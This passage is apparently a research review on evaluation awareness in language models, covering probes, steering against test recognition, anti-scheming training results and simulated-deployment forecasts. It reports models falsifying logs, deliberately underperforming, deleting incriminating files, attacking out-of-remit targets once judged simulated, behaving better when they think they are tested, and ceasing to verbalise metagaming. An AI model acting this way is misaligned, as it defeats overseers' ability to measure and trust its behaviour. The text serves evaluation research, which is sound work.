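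A probe for evaluation awareness may respond partly to the format of a text. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on a smaller model to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. When another model rewrote ordinary chat messages in the layout of benchmark questions, the standard probe labelled 94.5 per cent of them as evaluation. The construction of the QwQ-32B probe avoids this flaw because every text appears with both answers. Its score of 0.814 could still partly reflect differences in format between the testing texts and the deployment texts.

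Another of Devbunova's results is harder to dismiss. A second probe, trained so that it could not rely on format, classified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten messages as evaluation. Yet neither probe flagged any of the harmful requests from two safety benchmarks. A probe can therefore do well on its own validation texts and still miss the kind of test that SorryBench represents.

### Does the refusal component bypass awareness?

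Feng and colleagues treat the push towards refusal as a separate path from awareness, but at least some of it is arguably part of awareness's effect. If a neuron becomes active because the model has recognised a test, and its output pushes towards refusal, then that push is how recognition leads to refusal, and it belongs to the arrow from M to Y. Preserving it would block the last step of awareness's effect, and the 57 per cent would include some of the effect that the experiment was meant to isolate.

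Alternatively, the neurons may respond to several things, including harmful content and signs of a test, and make refusal more likely whenever any of them is present. The edit would then weaken refusal of requests that the model takes to be real, and this effect would be unrelated to evaluation awareness.

The published split is not enough to decide between these. Researchers could do so with a difference-in-differences comparison, trying both versions of the edit on requests with and without a clear sign of a test. If preserving the refusal component restores refusals equally in both groups, the push does not depend on recognising a test. If it restores them mainly when the sign is present, much of the 57 per cent is due to awareness. Until someone runs this comparison, it is safer to say that about half of the fall passes through the refusal direction, whatever activated the neurons.

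### The missing fourth condition

If the paths interact, the split also depends on which change comes first. Feng and colleagues first change everything except the refusal component (A to C), then the component itself (C to B).

Testing the opposite order requires a fourth condition, D, which removes only the refusal component of the neurons' output. At each layer, the change is (r · Δ)r instead of Δ. Suppose refusals in D were 58.5 per cent, an invented figure. Removing the component by itself would then lower refusals by 1.2 points, compared with 3.3 when the rest of the edit is already in place, and its share of the effect would be 21 per cent instead of 57. Such a gap might arise because awareness and the direct push can each sustain a refusal alone, so removing one has more effect when the other is already gone. The refusal component is already calculated for condition C, so the experiment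 needs no new method.

### Sorting rollouts by a chance event

Another difficulty with the division between missing text and internal changes is that it depends on whether the untouched model mentioned a test in one particular run, which is partly a matter of luck. Across six untouched runs of SorryBench, Feng and colleagues found usable mentions in 241 rollouts, which came from 114 requests. On average, a request that drew a mention at least once did so in only about a third of its runs. Likewise, when the researchers reran cases selected for having no mention, this time with random neurons edited, 5 to 9 per cent of rollouts mentioned a test. Using the same random seed in both conditions does not prevent this, because the two texts diverge as soon as one word differs.

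Mentions of a test are probably related to refusals even within a single request, so luck can do harm. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Qwen3-32B responded to one harmful request 500 times. It refused in 39 per cent of the 346 rollouts that mentioned a test and in 19 per cent of the 154 that did not. The request was identical every time, so the difference must come from how each rollout happened to unfold.

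Selecting rollouts with a mention therefore also selects rollouts in which the model was unusually inclined to refuse. If the same requests are run again without any edit, some of those refusals will disappear, and some new ones will appear among the rollouts without a mention. The overall rate does not change, but the calculation would attribute a loss to missing text and a gain to internal changes.

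The numbers are small enough for this to matter. The untouched model refused in about 101 of the 108 rollouts that mentioned a test. If a second untouched run of the same requests gave 97 refusals, resampling alone would have removed 4 refusals from the group with mentions and added 4 to the other group. For the edit of 10,000 neurons, the effect attributed to missing text would change from a loss of 3 refusals to a gain of 1, and the effect attributed to internal changes would go from a loss of 29 to a loss of 33. The refusal component would stay at 43, because its calculation does not sort the rollouts by whether they mention a test.

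This is an inference from the design, not a result that Feng and colleagues report. If it is right, it strengthens their claim that the text matters little, and the share attributed to internal changes is somewhat too low. If mentions and refusals were negatively related within requests, that share would be too high instead.

A direct check is to run the unedited model twice with different random seeds. Researchers would sort the rollouts by mentions in the first run, then use the second run in place of condition C. Because neither run is edited, any loss or gain in either group comes from resampling, and researchers can subtract it from the published terms. With only 108 mentions, a single pair of runs would be noisy, so several pairs would be better. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) argues for repeated sampling in general, because a reasoning model has many possible chains of thought for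 each prompt and one sample is not enough to establish what caused the answer.

With enough runs, researchers could stop sorting individual rollouts. For each request, they could instead estimate how often the unedited model mentions a test. They could then compare requests of similar severity to see whether the edit lowers refusals more where those mentions are common.

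## Safety benchmarks when training also changes test recognition

A developer trains a model to behave better, tests it before and after, and finds less bad behaviour the second time. The proxy is now the benchmark score, and the behaviour of interest is what the model does in deployment, with real users and real tools. The usual argument runs:

1. Training lowered the rate of bad behaviour in tests.
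2. Test behaviour tracks deployment behaviour equally well before and after training.
3. Therefore, training lowered the rate of bad behaviour in deployment.

The test results support the first premise. The second, the tracking premise, often goes unstated. Heidari and colleagues point out that benchmarks rely on the assumption that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in deployment. The argument depends on the stronger assumption that this relation still holds after the training.

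### How far the gap can widen

Let B be the rate of bad behaviour in tests, D the rate in deployment, and G = D − B the gap between them. With 0 for before training and 1 for after,

D₁ − D₀ = (B₁ − B₀) + (G₁ − G₀)

The argument holds if the gap stays constant. If the gap widens, the conclusion is still true as long as the gap widens by less than the test rate fell.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and in 2 per cent of those it recognises as tests. Training changes neither rate, but makes the model better at recognising tests. It still takes every situation in deployment to be real.

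| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model recognises | 20% | 80% |
| Bad behaviour in tests | 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4% | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% |
| Bad behaviour in deployment | 10% | 10% |
| Gap | 1.6 points | 6.4 points |

The test rate falls by more than half, while users see no improvement.

Recognising a test can also make models behave worse. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) cites work in which recognition rarely changed behaviour, and the direction varied when it did. In one simulated evaluation, models attacked targets outside their remit only after reasoning that the targets were simulated. If models behave worse when they think nothing is at stake, better recognition could hide a real improvement in their behaviour.

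Safety scores can also depend on the deployment configuration, meaning the software that surrounds a model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares configurations and reports that the safety rate on TruthfulQA was between 1 and 38 percentage points lower, depending on the model, under one that splits a task into parts and merges the results. Anyone making a claim about "deployment" therefore has to specify the configuration.

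### Fewer covert actions, more awareness

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained models to reason about written principles before acting. Covert actions, such as falsifying a log or deliberately underperforming, fell sharply in tests after the training, but evaluation awareness, the models' recognition that they were being tested, rose. Hobbhahn, one of the researchers, says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that some of the training at least doubled it. The team had removed examples that mentioned evaluation from the training material, so the models were not simply copying such remarks.

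To find out whether awareness contributed to the fall in covert actions, the researchers altered the models' reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed passages about being evaluated, and rarer when they inserted such passages from other transcripts into reasoning that had none. Hobbhahn describes the changes as statistically clear but incomplete, and suggests that removing the visible passages may not remove all the awareness behind them.

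These experiments show that reasoning about evaluation affected covert actions. How much of the training's benefit depended on it is a separate question, which requires the same removal before and after training. With invented rates of covert action:

| | Before training | After training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning left alone | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Passages about evaluation removed | 12% | 4% | 8 points |

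Removing the passages quadruples the trained model's rate, but 8 of the 9 points of improvement remain. If the rates in the bottom row were 10 and 7 per cent, only 3 points would remain.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that some of this awareness arose during a phase of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve the capabilities of its o3 model. Over that phase, stated awareness of alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in those tests and stayed at zero in capability tests. The increase came before any safety training, so safety training can't be the only source of the awareness. Greater awareness did not reliably improve behaviour. In a scenario about falsifying a survey on power-seeking, the model increasingly reasoned about oversight, but its misaligned actions showed no significant net change. OpenAI notes that a model can recognise an alignment test and still conclude, wrongly,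 that the test rewards following harmful instructions.

Between the end of that phase and the release of o3, metagaming (reasoning about oversight) and misaligned actions moved together in two scenarios, but in opposite directions:

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

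The first row shows an apparent success for alignment training, but OpenAI says the model may have learnt either to act well for good reasons or merely to stop verbalising its metagaming, and that its researchers are still working on a way to tell which. The second row is an exception among the scenarios, and it shows that more awareness does not always mean better test behaviour.

During the capabilities training, the model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario. Researchers found these words only through extensive manual review. A measure of awareness based on words like "test" would have missed some of this reasoning, and more of it later in training.

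Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed, and the models scored safer. Donnelly and colleagues summarise the result as showing that knowledge about evaluations may make models safer even when they don't verbalise any awareness of being tested. A developer who compared only stated awareness before and after training would find no reason to doubt the tracking premise.

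The result has two possible explanations. The documents may have helped the models to recognise tests, which would widen the gap between their behaviour in tests and in real use. Or they may have taught the models what evaluators regard as good behaviour, which the models could also apply with real users. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training another model on documents that describe the same good behaviour without mentioning tests, then comparing its responses with theirs on requests that look like ordinary use. The question also matters outside experiments, because papers about evaluation are public and can end up in any model's training data.

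### Steering against awareness

Developers now try to estimate how much test recognition improves a model's behaviour by suppressing its internal representation of being tested and running the tests again. If the model then misbehaves more, they attribute the difference to test recognition. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, is an early and unusually detailed example.

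Anthropic's researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered against each direction at every token, adjusted the strength by trial and error, and discarded garbled transcripts.

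| Test | Unsteered: mentions of evaluation | Unsteered: misaligned actions | Steered: misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, which offer a chance to misbehave unnoticed (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, steering against any of the directions reduced mentions of evaluation, and most directions produced misaligned actions at rates between zero and 5 per cent. Steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced these mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, so strong disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the results.

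The 8–9 per cent figure is a rough estimate of the gap. With 9 cases in 100 prompts, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 16 per cent, and because the figure is the highest of 14 results, it will tend to be too high. Steering that leaves some recognition intact would make the estimate too low, but it would be too high if steering also weakened ethical behaviour directly. Anthropic could not rule out this direct effect, but considered it less likely because the contrasting prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct. In one steered transcript, the model deleted incriminating files without reasoning aloud about the deletion, which is unusual for misaligned behaviour without steering. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning.

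The tracking premise is about change over training, so testing it requires steering an earlier version of the model too. Anthropic steered an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned evaluation less often than the final model, misbehaved slightly more, and was more sensitive to steering. On the honeypots, some steering directions raised the snapshot's rate of misbehaviour above that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably accounts for some of the fall in misaligned behaviour over training, but that the model had also improved independently of it. Ordinary tests could hardly have shown this, because both versions already scored close to zero on them.

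Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11 per cent of the honeypots, more than the final Sonnet 4.5 did even under steering. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* takes this as a sign that the new model is at least as aligned as its predecessors. If awareness of being tested also reduced Sonnet 4's misaligned actions, the comparison understates Sonnet 4.5's advantage, because the 11 per cent was measured without steering.

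### What later system cards report

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed parts of the training that had encouraged talk of evaluation and stopped training on honeypot-like prompts. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering still reduced mentions of evaluation but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. He tentatively suggests that the new training made the model rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

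The steering may also have been too weak. Hua notes that Anthropic steered only the middle layer, and recommends steering several layers until mentions of being tested disappear. Another commenter objected that recognition could still affect behaviour after mentions disappear, for instance if steering only made the model less inclined to say controversial things. Hua replied that stated and unstated awareness should fall together when the steering direction comes from contrasting prompts rather than examples of stated awareness. That is plausible, but counting mentions can't confirm it. In QwQ-32B, steering with such prompts reduced refusals much more clearly than it reduced mentions.

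Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 against awareness of being tested in automated behavioural audits, as it had with Sonnet 4.5, and in tests of agentic misalignment, deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. It also tried to estimate awareness that the model did not put into words. thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the overall finding that suppressing awareness modestly increased some forms of misaligned behaviour.

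Stated awareness had risen again by June 2026, when Anthropic described it in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card as significantly higher than in earlier models. Anthropic also said that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. The following month, it reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model yet on the automated audit. This record score supports the first premise of the argument, but it supports the conclusion only if the gap between behaviour in the audit and in real use has not also widened.

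Outside readers are less confident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that because the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they judge, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model too often verbalised awareness that it was being evaluated.

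### Does success on a model organism transfer?

Steering has passed one test in which the researchers knew how the steered model should behave, because they had built the difference between its test and deployment behaviour into it. Hua and colleagues had trained their type-hint organism to treat any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering the model towards deployment overrode this cue, and steering it towards evaluation brought out the test behaviour.

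An ordinary model differs from the organism in several ways. The organism learnt a specific trigger from its training documents, whereas ordinary models infer a test from many cues, such as a question's format or an implausible story. Using type hints is also a harmless habit with few causes besides test recognition. Whether a model deletes incriminating files depends on its ethical dispositions, its caution and its understanding of the scenario, and steering could disturb any of these. And with an ordinary model, nobody knows the deployment rate that the steered test is supposed to reproduce.

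Of the directions Donnelly and colleagues tried for steering their own model organism, the one from Hua's 16 pairs of prompts worked best without loss of performance. But directions of this kind did little better than guessing when used as probes on the same organism, so success in changing behaviour does not show that a direction measures test recognition.

One suggestion in the discussion of Hua's post was to build more natural contrast pairs by turning real user queries into artificial tests that differ in little except whether the situation is real. Hua thought this was worth trying, but guessed that the open-weight models of the time could not detect such subtle differences.

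The most direct check would use behaviour common enough to count in deployment. A developer could steer a model during tests, record the predicted rate of the behaviour before release, and compare it with the rate in real use. Accurate predictions for several models would justify some trust in steered tests of that kind of behaviour. They would be weaker evidence about rare and serious misconduct, which may depend on test awareness in a different way.

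### Tests built from real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made forecasts of this kind without steering. Their method, developed at OpenAI, works as follows:

1. Sample recent conversations with a model already in use, with identifying information removed.
2. Cut each one after a user's message, and let the unreleased model write the next reply.
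3. Have an AI grader count each type of bad behaviour in the replies, and use the rate as a forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and 20 types of bad behaviour. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. On the types where a comparison was possible, it was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests made of prompts that had previously caused bad behaviour.

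The forecasts of actual rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the real figures. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although it did better on 8 of the 11 types that changed substantially. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2.

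Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Using conversations from an older model mattered less. If the simulated environment had matched the real one exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The simulated conversations looked far less like tests than standard evaluations did. The researchers measured this in GPT-5.2:

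| Measure | Standard evaluations | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call classifies the transcript as an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about the oversight process | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

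A reader of the online post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked whether the remaining test awareness was concentrated in the situations that matter for safety. This is possible even though the average rate is low. A rate of 0.018 per cent is 18 conversations in 100,000. If some type of misconduct would otherwise occur in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, awareness could suppress every case in the simulation and still look negligible overall. Williams and colleagues could check this by measuring awareness separately in conversations that offer an opportunity for each type of misconduct.

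To test a claim about training, the developer can run the old and new models on the same conversations. This removes differences in what users ask, but the comparison is not quite symmetrical because the old model wrote the earlier replies in those conversations.

Models that act through tools are harder to simulate because tool results depend on files and services outside the conversation. The researchers used another model to invent the tool responses, and gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With this help, a judge comparing real and simulated transcripts picked the simulated one as real 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent without it. Few outsiders could assemble this material. They can use public conversations from the WildChat dataset instead, but the average error for chat then rises from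 a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

A simulation can also be too small to catch rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. Oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards would help, unless the new model has abilities that would not be used in any of the old conversations.

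### Measuring behaviour in real use

Measuring a model's behaviour after release doesn't require assuming that a test resembles deployment. It can also find problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, showed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole task histories before restoring limited access.

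When researchers measure a model's behaviour in real use, harm can happen before anyone measures it. Limiting use to employees exposes fewer people, but employees may give the model different work from the public, so its behaviour with them may not fully track its behaviour with the public. Researchers also need access to private conversations and a grader accurate enough to find rare events.

Even in real use, a model may behave well only when it thinks it is being monitored. OpenAI found reasoning about oversight in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations from internal use of its coding tool, Codex, and in about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies. These low rates include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

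A fall in bad behaviour after a release may also have causes other than training. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because of changes to system prompts and other adjustments. A developer could control for these changes by randomly assigning users to the old or new model during the same weeks, with the same system prompt and grader. It would need about 470,000 independent conversations with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 cases per 100,000.
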